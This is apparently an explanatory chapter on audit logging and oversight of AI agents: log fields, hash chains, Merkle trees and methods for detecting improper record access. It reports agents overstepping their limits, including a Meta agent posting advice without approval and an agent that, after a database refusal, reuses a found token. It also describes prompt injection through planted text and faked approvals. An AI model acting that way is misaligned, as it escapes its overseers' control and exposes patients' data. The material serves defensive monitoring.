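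The database's log records every request that reached the database, by whatever route, and what the database did in response. It doesn't record the reason for a request, and it includes Ana's name only if the agent's token does. It also doesn't show text that an outsider planted in an error log.

The company should keep both the trace and the database's log, and give each request a number that appears in both. If a change appears only in the database's log, something reached the database without going through the harness, perhaps with a stray token. If a call appears only in the trace, either it never reached the database or its log entry was removed.

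### The fields of an entry

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to whoever delegated it and contest it afterwards. For that, an entry needs nine fields. Suppose version 4.2 adds a column to the appointments table, and the company lets the deployment agent use its own permission for that step, as described earlier. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
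|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 3 March, 14:07:31.482 UTC | Did the change come before or after the first errors? |
| **Agent** | deployment-agent, copy 1 | Whose access should Ana cut off? |
| **Person represented** | Ana | Who asked for this? |
| **Operation** | alter | Did the agent read the data or change something? |
| **Resource** | production database, appointments table | Was this production or staging? |
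| **Arguments** | add column "reminder_channel", text, may be empty | What exactly changed, and how can someone undo it? |
| **Permission relied on** | agent's own right to alter production, token no. 8812 | Why did the database allow it? |
| **Approval** | no. 311, by the manager at 13:52 UTC, for version 4.2, first use | Did anyone agree to this change? |
| **Result** | succeeded, column added | Did it happen, or did the agent only try? |

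The permission field matters because Ana isn't allowed to alter production, and an investigator who saw her name without that field might conclude that she had exceeded her permissions. "First use" matters because, according to research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times. The system that issued the approval has to count each use, since the agent's history may no longer include the first attempt.

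Bindschaedler and colleagues split some of these fields further. Their system records the action the model proposed separately from the command that actually ran, which would reveal whether the harness had altered the call. It also records which policy checked the action and the verdict, so the log includes refused requests. Other fields identify the version of the agent's code and the entry in another agent's log that led to the current one.

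Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check on a harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. They designed the incidents and queries themselves, so results in real investigations will be less clear-cut, but text searches of long logs commonly return many irrelevant matches.

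### NIST's audit controls

AU-3, one of the audit-log controls in NIST's SP 800-53, requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. That covers most of the nine fields. NIST suggests recording the access rule that applied but doesn't require it, and AU-3 doesn't mention approvals. A company that meets AU-3's requirements could therefore still be unable to explain why its database accepted the agent's change.

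AU-2 requires the organization to choose which events to log and explain why they are enough for an investigation. NIST accepts that a system able to log every file access may do so only in specific circumstances, because logging them all can slow the system. The booking company could reasonably leave such detailed logging off in staging but log every read of the customer-records table.

Under AU-8, each timestamp must use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or have a known offset from it. The organization sets the required precision, which matters more for agents than for people. If the database's clock runs two seconds ahead of the pipeline's, Ana can still follow a colleague's afternoon of work, but an agent may take several actions in those two seconds, and the combined log will show them in the wrong order.

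AU-9 requires organizations to protect logs from unauthorized reading, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. NIST's optional enhancements include write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic checks, and approval by two people before anyone deletes or moves entries. Another enhancement restricts who may manage logging, because a privileged user who is being audited could switch it off.

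Under the booking company's access matrix, none of the three principals can write to the audit log, but whoever administers the server that stores the log can bypass the matrix. Ana probably administers most servers. The company could keep the log in a separate cloud account that the manager controls and give Ana read access.

### When the tool calls look correct

A complete log of tool calls may still not explain a mistake. Suppose Ana starts a long session by telling the deployment agent not to change the appointments table during clinic hours. Later the harness runs short of space and replaces the early conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary leaves out her instruction, and the agent changes the table at noon. The tool log shows a permitted and approved change, but not what happened to the instruction. This failure is common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in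 which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints.

They therefore have the harness write a record whenever information moves into or out of the agent's context, memory or environment:

| Event | What the harness records |
|---|---|
| **The agent reads something** | source, level of trust, hash of the text |
| **The harness loads rules or memories** | hashes of the rule files, tool descriptions and memories |
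| **Compaction** | which constraints and identifiers the summary kept, and where the full text is |
| **The agent stores or merges memories** | the texts they came from, their authority, any entries they replace |
| **The agent acts** | tool, arguments, permission, approval and its number of uses, time |
| **The agent returns to an earlier state** | which saved states the harness restored, and which effects remain |
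| **The agent delegates** | the task, data and permissions it passed on, and the result |

A hash, explained below, is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. With these records, Ana could see that her instruction was in the context before compaction and missing afterwards.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the others each contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs per kind. The faults included planted instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in compaction, and an approval reused after the agent had returned to an earlier state. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and a trace in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software.

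| | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenTelemetry trace** | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| **Tool-call log** | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **New records, fixed checks only** | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| **New records, all checks** | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks compare hashes, labels and identifiers without a model. They missed only cases in which a summary reworded the text and dropped a constraint but kept every identifier. Catching those cases required a model to compare the meanings, and planted text could mislead that model too.

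The scores partly reflect the design of the test, because Shah and Kathrotia built the harness and chose faults of the kinds their records are meant to reveal. A tool-call log was unlikely to reveal them. The result is good evidence that ordinary traces lack information needed to explain such faults, but only weak evidence of how many faults the new records would catch in a live system. The most useful comparison is among the new records. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields showing which text each piece of content came from, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop for any group of fields they removed.

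### Missing approvals and timestamps

Shah and Kathrotia also cite a finding that existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. It comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which examined only recorded runs from three security benchmarks, not logs from companies. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. All three benchmarks recorded the order of the calls but no real timestamps.

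Kekatos and colleagues checked the AgentDojo runs against rules such as "an irreversible action requires an earlier approval". Because AgentDojo has no approvals, this rule flagged every irreversible action, as a simple list of risky tools would have done. Their five rules together caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Missing timestamps made it impossible to check other policies, such as one that accepts consent from 12 hours ago but not from 48 hours ago.

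AgentDojo's runs lack approvals because the user sends only one message, at the start, and has no later chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues compared them with runs from τ-bench, a benchmark whose rules tell the agent to get confirmation before making changes. In 52.5% of τ-bench's 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. The gap therefore comes from how researchers build attack benchmarks, and is little evidence of what a company's harness records. Ana can check her own harness by looking for approval no. 311 in its records.

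A log with the right fields can still mislead if an attacker can control what goes in them. One of Kekatos's rules flagged payments to anyone who hadn't appeared in earlier account data. When the researchers planted a single line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the check. They then changed the rule to trust a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who took over the directory itself would still succeed.

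The same applies to the approval field in the booking company's log. If the harness fills it from text the agent has read, an outsider can fake an approval by typing "approved by Ana" into the booking form. The entry should contain the number that the approval system issued.

### Hash chains

Many intruders try to remove their traces. Muneeb Akhter, one of the dismissed twins, asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. A log is tamper-evident if deleting or altering its entries leaves a detectable sign. The NIST tenets that Booth presented call for tamper evidence, but Wang and colleagues found that little of the work they surveyed reported it.

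Tamper evidence usually relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short, fixed-length string. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Both logging systems described here use SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before:

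*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the hash of entry *n*. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, part of the deployment agent's log might be:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **101** | starts version 4.2 | 3fa1 | 9c27 |
| **102** | adds column to production database | 9c27 | 51be |
| **103** | finishes version 4.2 | 51be | d804 |

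Suppose someone changes "production" to "staging" in entry 102. The entry's hash is now e6f0, but entry 103 still contains the old hash, 51be, so a check of the chain fails there. Updating the hash stored in entry 103 changes that entry's own hash, and the check then fails at entry 104. To hide the edit, the person has to recalculate every later entry.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole store can rebuild the chain, and the rebuilt chain would pass every check because each entry would match its neighbours. The Flight Recorder takes about 48 microseconds per entry, so at that rate an intruder could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute.

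The company can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't change it. If the system emails the number and hash of the newest entry to the company's accountant every hour, anyone can later recalculate the chain up to that entry and compare the result with the emailed hash. An edit to entry 102 would make the two differ.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone detected edits at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. It also missed forks, in which an operator shows two versions of the log to different people, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the versions with hashes published elsewhere exposed every fork.

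Their system publishes its hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that publishing one hash per 100 entries costs $2.30 for 100,000 entries. They recommend this for disputes between organizations that haven't agreed on anyone to trust. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

Published hashes don't protect entries written since the last publication, so with hourly emails an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of entries. The hashes also can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, so an intruder who controls the logging server can add false entries that fit the chain. An action that never reached the log leaves no gap in the chain, which is another reason to compare the harness's trace with the database's log. If an intruder deletes the log, the accountant's hash proves that the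 log existed but can't restore it, so the company needs a second copy elsewhere.

### Merkle trees

If a clinic wanted proof that the entry for version 4.2 is genuine, the booking company would have to hand over every entry between that one and the next published hash if it used a simple chain. With one published hash per million entries, that could be about half a gigabyte of records, most of them about other clinics.

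A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. The system hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The company publishes the root.

With eight entries, there are four hashes on the next level, then two, then the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The clinic combines them in order and checks that the result matches the published root. If the company has changed entry 3, the result won't match.

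Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a tree of *N* entries needs about log₂ *N* hashes. For a million entries, it needs 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The other hashes reveal nothing readable about the other clinics. Bindschaedler and colleagues extend this by encrypting each entry's content with its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can work out the key to every entry in it.

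### Volume and logging failures

The entries are small. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so if the booking company's agents generate 5,000 a day, the log grows by just under a gigabyte a year. Writing a record typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds, which is negligible next to a database query. The full text that an agent reads takes much more space, so the records contain only its hash and location. Screenshots take the most space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving those for a thousand records could take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

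Storage can still fill up, and the logging system can fail. NIST requires an alert when either happens and lets the organization decide how to respond, such as by overwriting the oldest entries or shutting the system down. Overwriting is risky when the log records agents' actions, because an intruder could make an agent generate thousands of harmless entries until they replace the incriminating ones. Shah and Kathrotia list such flooding among the attacks their design doesn't stop.

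Refusing all work when the log is unavailable is safer but could prolong an outage. The booking company could make the deployment agent wait, since a release is rarely urgent. It could let the on-call agent continue with a short list of actions, recorded in a simpler backup log.

### Secrets in the log

The arguments field makes the log useful, but it can also expose sensitive data. If an agent searches for a patient by name, the log records the name, and anyone who can read the log can get around the access list for the customer-records table. Tokens pose a similar problem, so the example entry includes the token's number but not the token. NIST warns that audit records can reveal personal information through the inputs they store or through patterns of use. It offers an optional control that limits such information to what the organization has identified as necessary.

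Replacing a telephone number with its hash doesn't hide it well, because a computer can hash every possible number within minutes and look for the one that matches. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. Investigators can still see that two entries concern the same number, and those with the key can check whether the number belongs to a particular patient. Text that investigators may need to read in full belongs in a separate encrypted store with its own access list.

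Encryption also helps when the company has to erase personal data, because deleting an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering. If the chain contains only hashes and the encrypted content is stored elsewhere, the company can destroy the key and leave the chain intact. In the Flight Recorder, the company must destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because the system can otherwise derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this always satisfies European data protection law.

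### Retention and the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers and professional users of these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

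Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and agents that release booking software or restart its database probably don't qualify. The booking company has its own reasons to keep entries for more than six months. With a shorter record, it might remove permissions that an agent uses only once a year, as discussed earlier. Investigations can require even older entries. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source of anything an agent has stored in memory for as long as the memory exists, because a planted instruction may not take effect until a much later session. The company should keep entries for reads of the customer-records table at least as long as it might take a patient to notice and complain (see "Finding unauthorised use of sensitive records in access logs").

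## Finding unauthorised use of sensitive records in access logs

Few patients learn who has read their records, so the booking company can't rely on complaints to reveal misuse and has to search the log. If Ana looks up her neighbour in the customer-records table, the database runs the query because she has permission to read the table, and the log entry looks like any other.

Regulators call this unauthorised access even though the system allowed it, because Ana had no legitimate purpose. *Curiosity is not an excuse*, by the head of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator (Arnold, 2026), distinguishes being able to view a record from having a legitimate need to.

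Hospitals have studied the problem longest because they can't solve it by narrowing permissions. A patient may come into anyone's care at any time, and Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, note that medical students and junior doctors can change departments every week. Hospitals therefore let many more people open a record than will ever need it, then look for misuse afterwards and find a lot of it. ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) counts more than 300 reports from health organisations between January and mid-November. Eastern Eye's *NHS staff accessing patient records* gives 3,029 incidents over five years at 79 English hospital and ambulance trusts. Another 64 trusts gave no exact figure, and the total leaves out any incidents that trusts missed.

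Hospital staff usually open one patient's record at a time, and the log records which patient it was. An engineer can retrieve thousands of patients' records with one query, and many databases log the query without the rows it returned. The booking company therefore has to record which patients' records each query returned, along with the fields described in the previous section. Hospitals can also match most reads to an appointment or test order, but an engineering team's tickets, alerts and releases rarely refer to a specific patient.

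### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags every access that fits a written description, such as an employee opening the record of a colleague, relative or celebrity. It works from the first day, and the reviewer can easily explain it to the person whose access it flagged.

Rules suit hospitals partly because staff who snoop tend to look up a few patients in the news. After the attack at Vancouver's Lapu Lapu Day festival in April 2025, 36 health workers snooped 71 times on 16 of the victims, half of those treated, according to Global News' *After tragedy, Lapu Lapu victims were victims of ‘snooping’ at hospitals*. The health authorities began audits and flagged the files within days, but this was too late to stop the breaches, which had begun on the day of the attack. British Columbia's privacy commissioner recommended real-time monitoring.

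Such rules also flag many innocent people. Henrys (2026), in *NHS staff snooping on medical records is ‘disgraceful breach of patient trust’*, reports that about 40 staff in Cambridge opened the record of a three-year-old hurt in a crocodile pit. A badly injured child needs care from many people, so the hospital had to find out which staff had a reason to open the record. Eastern Eye reports that in 106 of 107 recorded cases at a hospital in King's Lynn, staff had looked at their own records.

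The booking company could flag any read of a patient who shares a surname or telephone number with an employee, and any query that returns more than 50 patients. When an agent reads the record, the first rule has to compare the patient with the person the agent is acting for. If Ben asks the support agent about his sister, the rule works only if the log names Ben. Even then, it would miss an old friend who has a different surname and telephone number.

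*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) tested rules for detecting improper access on a simulated log of 500 sessions at eight health providers. Of these, 99 were improper, for reasons such as opening a record long after discharge or at unusual hours. According to the abstract, the rules caught all 99, and about 85% of alerts were correct. But the rules describe the same patterns that the simulation used to create the improper sessions, so a high score was likely. The results also depend heavily on the thresholds, since a baseline version of the rules caught none of the improper sessions.

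### Explanation-based auditing

Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for a legitimate reason for each access to a hospital's patient records and leaves only the unexplained accesses for people to review. An explanation is a path through the hospital's database from the patient to the person who opened the record. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dave opened her record. An appointment with Dr Mike, who works in Dave's department, would also explain it, through a longer path. Each type of path is a template, which the software runs as a query over the whole log.

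They tested this on a week of access records from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained about 90% of the accesses. Many of the rest were left unexplained because they came from nurses and other colleagues of the doctor, and an appointment names only the doctor.

To fill that gap, Fabbri and LeFevre worked out who works together from the log itself. If *n*ᵢ users opened patient *i*'s record, the strength of the connection between users *u* and *v* is

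*w*(*u*, *v*) = Σ 1/*n*ᵢ², summed over every patient whose record both opened

Suppose two people both opened two records, one opened by three users in total and one opened only by them. The strength of their connection is 1/9 + 1/4, or 0.36. A record that 100 people opened would add only 0.0001, because sharing it is weak evidence that two people work together. An algorithm grouped the people with strong connections. One group matched the cancer centre. Another combined psychiatric staff with medical students training in psychiatry that week, a link that department codes would not have shown. With these groups, the templates explained over 94% of accesses.

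That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the accesses were repeats, in which the same user opened the same record again. Appointments, visits and documents with the user explained only about 11% of first accesses. Adding the groups explained many more, as did adding laboratory, medication and radiology orders. If every repeat is accepted as legitimate, a user whose first improper access goes undetected can reopen the same record without being flagged. The booking company should accept a repeat only if the earlier read had an explanation of its own.

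Fabbri and LeFevre had no confirmed snooping to test against, so they added fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. With the broadest useful groups, more than 90% of the first accesses they could explain were real. But randomly paired users and patients are seldom connected in the database, whereas a real snooper is often connected to the patient. For example, a nurse who is curious about a colleague's patient may have a connection to that patient that would make the access look legitimate.

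### Statistical anomaly detection

Anomaly detection learns what normal access looks like from past logs and scores each new access by how far it departs from that. It can catch misuse that nobody thought to write a rule for. Recent evidence for its use in hospitals comes mostly from synthetic data. Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, trained a neural network on synthetic hospital logs and reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of improper accesses caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real audit logs are rare. Simulated staff probably behave more predictably than real staff, so the score may be lower on real hospital logs.

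Google has tested a detector on real engineering systems. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe software that has scored employees' access to documents, database tables and internal services since 2018. Kantchelian and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Facade represents an employee by their job and the people they work with, based on meetings, code reviews and shared managers. It represents a document or table by the people who have opened it before. For training, Google uses real accesses as examples of normal behaviour, and creates abnormal ones by matching one employee's details with something a different employee opened. In theory, a model trained this way ranks accesses by their lift:

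lift = P(access | employee's context) ÷ P(access)

An access is more suspicious when its lift is lower. Suppose the customer-records table accounts for 1% of all reads at the booking company. If it accounts for 20% of reads by support staff, a read by one of them has a lift of 20. If it accounts for 0.01% of reads by engineers, a read by an engineer has a lift of 0.01 and deserves review. Dividing by the overall rate keeps reads of a table from seeming suspicious merely because few people use it.

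To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks acting as malicious insiders, for example by hunting for plans of an unreleased device. They made 980 relevant accesses, in a company that records about 10 billion a year after removing duplicates. Checking the most suspicious 1 in 100,000 accesses would have found four of the 980. Checking 1 in 10,000 would have found more, but would have required thousands of checks a day. Google got better results by ranking people instead of single accesses. Checking ten people a day, a small workload for a company with over 100,000 employees, would have caught three or four of the 15, assuming that analysts recognised every insider they examined.

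The volunteers deliberately looked outside their usual work, which is the behaviour Facade is designed to find. It can't detect misuse that resembles someone's normal job. It also treats a whole database table as one resource and ignores the query, so if Ana read the customer-records table every week, Facade would not detect that she had looked up her neighbour.

### Decoy records

A decoy record describes a patient who doesn't exist. Nobody has a reason to open it, so nearly every read is worth investigating. The exceptions are jobs that read every row, such as backups, and the company has to exclude these by name. The company also has to keep the decoys out of clinics' appointment lists, or a receptionist will open one to find out who the patient is.

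Decoys are better at catching people who browse or copy records than people who are curious about someone in particular. If *d* of the *N* records are decoys and someone opens *k* records at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is about

1 − (1 − *d*/*N*)^*k*

With 50 decoys among 50,000 records, someone who opens 100 records has a 10% chance of opening a decoy, and someone who opens 2,000 has an 86% chance. Anyone who copies the whole table copies all 50 decoys, but Ana's search for her neighbour doesn't touch any.

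In an engineering system, a decoy token may be more useful than a decoy patient. It could be left in a file like the one where the PocketOS agent found a real token. The decoy would grant no access, but any attempt to use it would reveal that a person or agent was trying out credentials. The alert would have to suspend the agent automatically, because the agent could do its damage before anyone read the alert. The decoy would not help if the agent found the real token first.

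### Why most alerts are false

Improper reads are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags proper ones. Suppose the log contains a million reads, 20 of them improper, and a detector catches 95% of the improper reads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the proper ones. It produces 19 correct alerts (95% of 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,980), so fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct.

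In general, if *m* of *n* reads are improper, *s* is the share of them that the detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = *sm* ÷ (*sm* + *f*(*n* − *m*))

*f* would have to fall to 0.0019%, or about 2 in 100,000, for half the alerts to be correct here. Judging by the figures in the abstract, the rules in Hoang's simulation wrongly flagged roughly 4.4% of proper sessions. That hardly reduced the share of alerts that were correct, because a fifth of the sessions were improper. The same rate would produce about 44,000 false alerts among the million reads.

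Explanations can help by removing proper reads before the detector runs. If they clear 95% of the proper reads and none of the improper ones, about 50,000 proper reads remain. At the same false-alarm rate, these produce 50 false alerts, and about 28% of all alerts are correct. The table shows what happens if those assumptions fail.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
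| **Detector alone** | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| **Explanations first** | 19 | 50 | 28% |
| **Explanations first, but they also clear 5 improper reads** | 14 | 50 | 22% |
| **Explanations first, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1%** | 19 | 500 | 3.7% |

The rise in the last row is quite likely, because the reads that explanations clear are mostly ordinary ones that the detector would not have flagged, and the remaining reads are unusual. At worst, all 1,000 of the detector's false alerts concern unexplained reads, so the explanations remove none of them and the share of alerts that are correct stays below 2%. Ana can measure the effect of the explanations by running the detector on past logs with and without them and checking a sample of the alerts by hand.

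Whether the share is good enough depends on the workload. If the booking company takes a year to reach a million reads and each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking the alerts from the detector alone takes 170 hours a year. Checking the 69 alerts in the second row takes less than 12. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at a large company with 10 million events a day produces 10,000 false alerts a day, and analysts soon start ignoring them.

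### Warning the people who look

A company that has confirmed an improper read must decide how to respond. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested the mildest response at a large academic medical centre. In the first seven months of 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating. The centre randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email that night. The email said they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that doing so violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. The centre postponed all discipline until the trial ended.

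| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | 219 | 225 |
| **Repeated the offence** | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| **Average improper accesses per person** | 1.02 | 2.45 |

This is a very large effect for an email, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial covered only one hospital over seven months, and people flagged in July had little time to reoffend. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized but also say the centre selected staff randomly, and they don't explain the contradiction. Their description of the statistics also mentions a test on Medicaid costs, which are unrelated to this trial. One of the three authors works at Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial can't show whether warnings deter a first offence, or whether some staff carried on in ways the system couldn't detect.

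The staff who received no email committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these (96%) involved the same patient as the staff member's first violation. An explanation-based audit with a template that accepts every repeat access would have cleared those 313.

Later checks confirmed that all the flagged accesses in the trial were improper. But a company that emails everyone its detector flags will mostly write to innocent people, 50 out of 69 even in the favourable case above. Instead of sending a warning, it could ask which ticket the read was for. An honest employee can answer in a minute, which supplies the missing explanation for the read. A snooper learns that the company noticed, though nobody has shown that a question deters people as well as a warning does.

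English hospitals have moved towards much harsher responses. NHS England's *NHS staff suspected of snooping on patient records to be immediately suspended*, from September 2026, tells them to suspend suspected staff and cut off their access while they investigate. This stops those staff from looking at patients' records again, but a hospital that treated every alert as grounds for suspicion would suspend 50 innocent people to stop 19 guilty ones, so a person should check each alert first. The company can suspend an agent much more quickly, because a false alarm delays some work but doesn't harm anyone's career.

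### What US health-privacy rules require

In the United States, organisations covered by HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, must by law review access logs. HIPAA's security rule requires them to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, according to the US health department (HHS, 2017). The same duty applies to contractors that handle this information for them, probably including the booking company if it served American clinics. A separate provision requires regular review of the records. University at Buffalo's *Information System Activity Review Policy* applies this provision to audit logs, access reports and reports of security incidents.

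The rule doesn't specify what a log must contain or how often anyone must review it, according to HIPAA Secure Now, a compliance company that summarised the regulator's guidance. This lets a small clinic do less than a hospital, but it also lets an organisation keep a log and barely look at it. The regulator enforces the duty. *OCR Puts Audit Controls on the Front Burner* (Hindmand, 2017) describes a settlement early that year as a sign that the regulator considers audit controls essential.

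Routine review works, but it can be slow. HIPAA Journal describes two cases in which routine audits caught employees who had been opening patients' records improperly for more than 12 months. The rule does not require any of the four detection methods, so the booking company could comply by having someone read a sample of entries every quarter. But if 20 of a million reads are improper, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including any of them.

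### Linking an agent's reads to tickets

Fabbri and LeFevre considered making doctors type a reason for each access, but thought it too burdensome. For an agent there is almost no burden, because when the support agent works on a ticket, its harness can attach the ticket's number to every read. As with approvals, the harness shouldn't take the number from the model or from text the model has read.

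A number alone proves little, so the company has to check that the ticket accounts for the read. This template does so:

```
SELECT log.entry
FROM   log, tickets, bookings
WHERE  log.ticket       = tickets.number
  AND  tickets.assignee = log.agent
  AND  tickets.creator <> log.agent
  AND  tickets.booking  = bookings.number
  AND  bookings.patient = log.patient
  AND  log.time BETWEEN tickets.opened AND tickets.closed
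```

The template clears a read if the agent was assigned an open ticket that someone else created about that patient's booking. If a clinic asks why Mrs Silva never got a reminder, for example, the template clears the agent's read of her record. If the agent also reads 30 other patients' records at the clinic to check whether they missed reminders too, those reads remain unexplained. They may be sensible, but a person should decide whether reminder faults justify them. If they do, Ana can add a template for that kind of ticket.

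For the support agent, the enforcement point can run the same check before each read and refuse any read that fails. This is safer than reviewing the log the next day, by which time an agent reading one record per second could have read 86,400. (The section "When an agent goes beyond its permissions" covers how long AI laboratories took to notice their own agents' misconduct.) The check is harder to apply to the on-call agent because it starts from a slow-database alert that names no patient.

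A matching ticket also doesn't prove the request was legitimate. Ben could open a ticket about his sister's booking, and an outsider who got into a clinic's account could open one about anybody. So the company should apply its fixed rules to the person who created the ticket, and check that the request came from the clinic that treats the patient.

Comparing current behaviour with past behaviour is less reliable for an agent than for a person, because an agent's work can change completely from one task to the next. Suppose the support agent usually reads one to three records per ticket, and Ana then has it investigate a fault that affects 200 patients. A detector based on the agent's history flags the whole investigation. Once that history includes several such investigations, the detector may accept 200 reads for a simple question about one booking.

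The company can reduce both errors by comparing each ticket with earlier tickets of the same kind. It might flag a booking question that leads to more than ten reads, but allow up to 300 reads for a reminder fault. A new kind of task has no history, so Ana has to set a limit in advance and check the first few tickets herself. She should do the same when the model changes.

Facade can't fill this gap. Kantchelian and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers to describe them by, and that finding a good substitute for this information remains an open question. One of Facade's methods for reducing false alarms could even hide misuse by agents. It discards a suspicious access when several similar employees do much the same thing at about the same time, because an attacker would find it hard to take over several people at once. But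 20 copies of one agent that read the same planted text may all make the same improper reads, and a filter of this kind would treat those reads as normal work.

### The data exposure at Meta

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which is based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, and for more than two hours engineers could see large amounts of data they were not authorised to see. The Information reports that this included user data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* adds that Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level. Meta confirmed the incident but said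 that nobody had mishandled user data.

The agent did its damage by posting advice that a person then acted on, so checking the agent's reads against tickets would not have prevented the exposure. The methods in this section do apply to the two hours that followed. Any engineer who opened the exposed data in that time had the system's permission but probably no legitimate reason, like Ana when she looked up her neighbour.

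The quickest warning would have come from a fixed rule that raises an alert when many more people can suddenly read a sensitive resource, because it doesn't depend on anyone opening the data. Explanations could then have separated the engineers who had a task involving the data from those who didn't. Anomaly detection might have flagged the first engineer from an unrelated team, but a filter like Facade's could have discarded the alert if several teammates had opened the same data. A decoy record would have raised an alert only if someone had opened it.

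The access log is also the best way to check a claim like Meta's. An investigator could list every read of the exposed data during those two hours and remove those by people who already had access. If nothing remained, and the log was complete, nobody could have misused the data through the exposure. If some reads remained, the investigator would have to ask the engineers who made them what they did with the data, because an access log doesn't record how people use data after reading it.

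## When an agent goes beyond its permissions

An access log can show that an agent read data it should have left alone, but not why. Suppose the booking company's log shows that someone used the on-call agent's machine to read the customer-records table at three in the morning. The agent made the request, and there are four possible causes.

| Cause | What happened | Where Ana would see it | Repair |
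|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken grant** | An administrator gave the agent permission to read the wrong table, and it used the permission in an ordinary search | the access list | correct the list |
| **Outside attacker** | A note in the booking form told the agent to copy the records | the text in the harness's trace | limit what can follow from strangers' text |
| **Misunderstood task** | Ana asked it to "check the customer data", meaning the invented data in staging | her own request | name the resource in the request |
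| **Task pursued past a limit** | The database refused the agent, which found Ana's token in a file and used that | a refusal, then a success under another name | replace the token, and look for other limits the agent has passed |

The causes often combine, as they did at PocketOS, where the agent guessed wrongly and its token allowed too much. But if the agent hit a limit and kept going, correcting one entry in the access list closes only that gap, and the agent may try another.

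### Which actions count as a control incident

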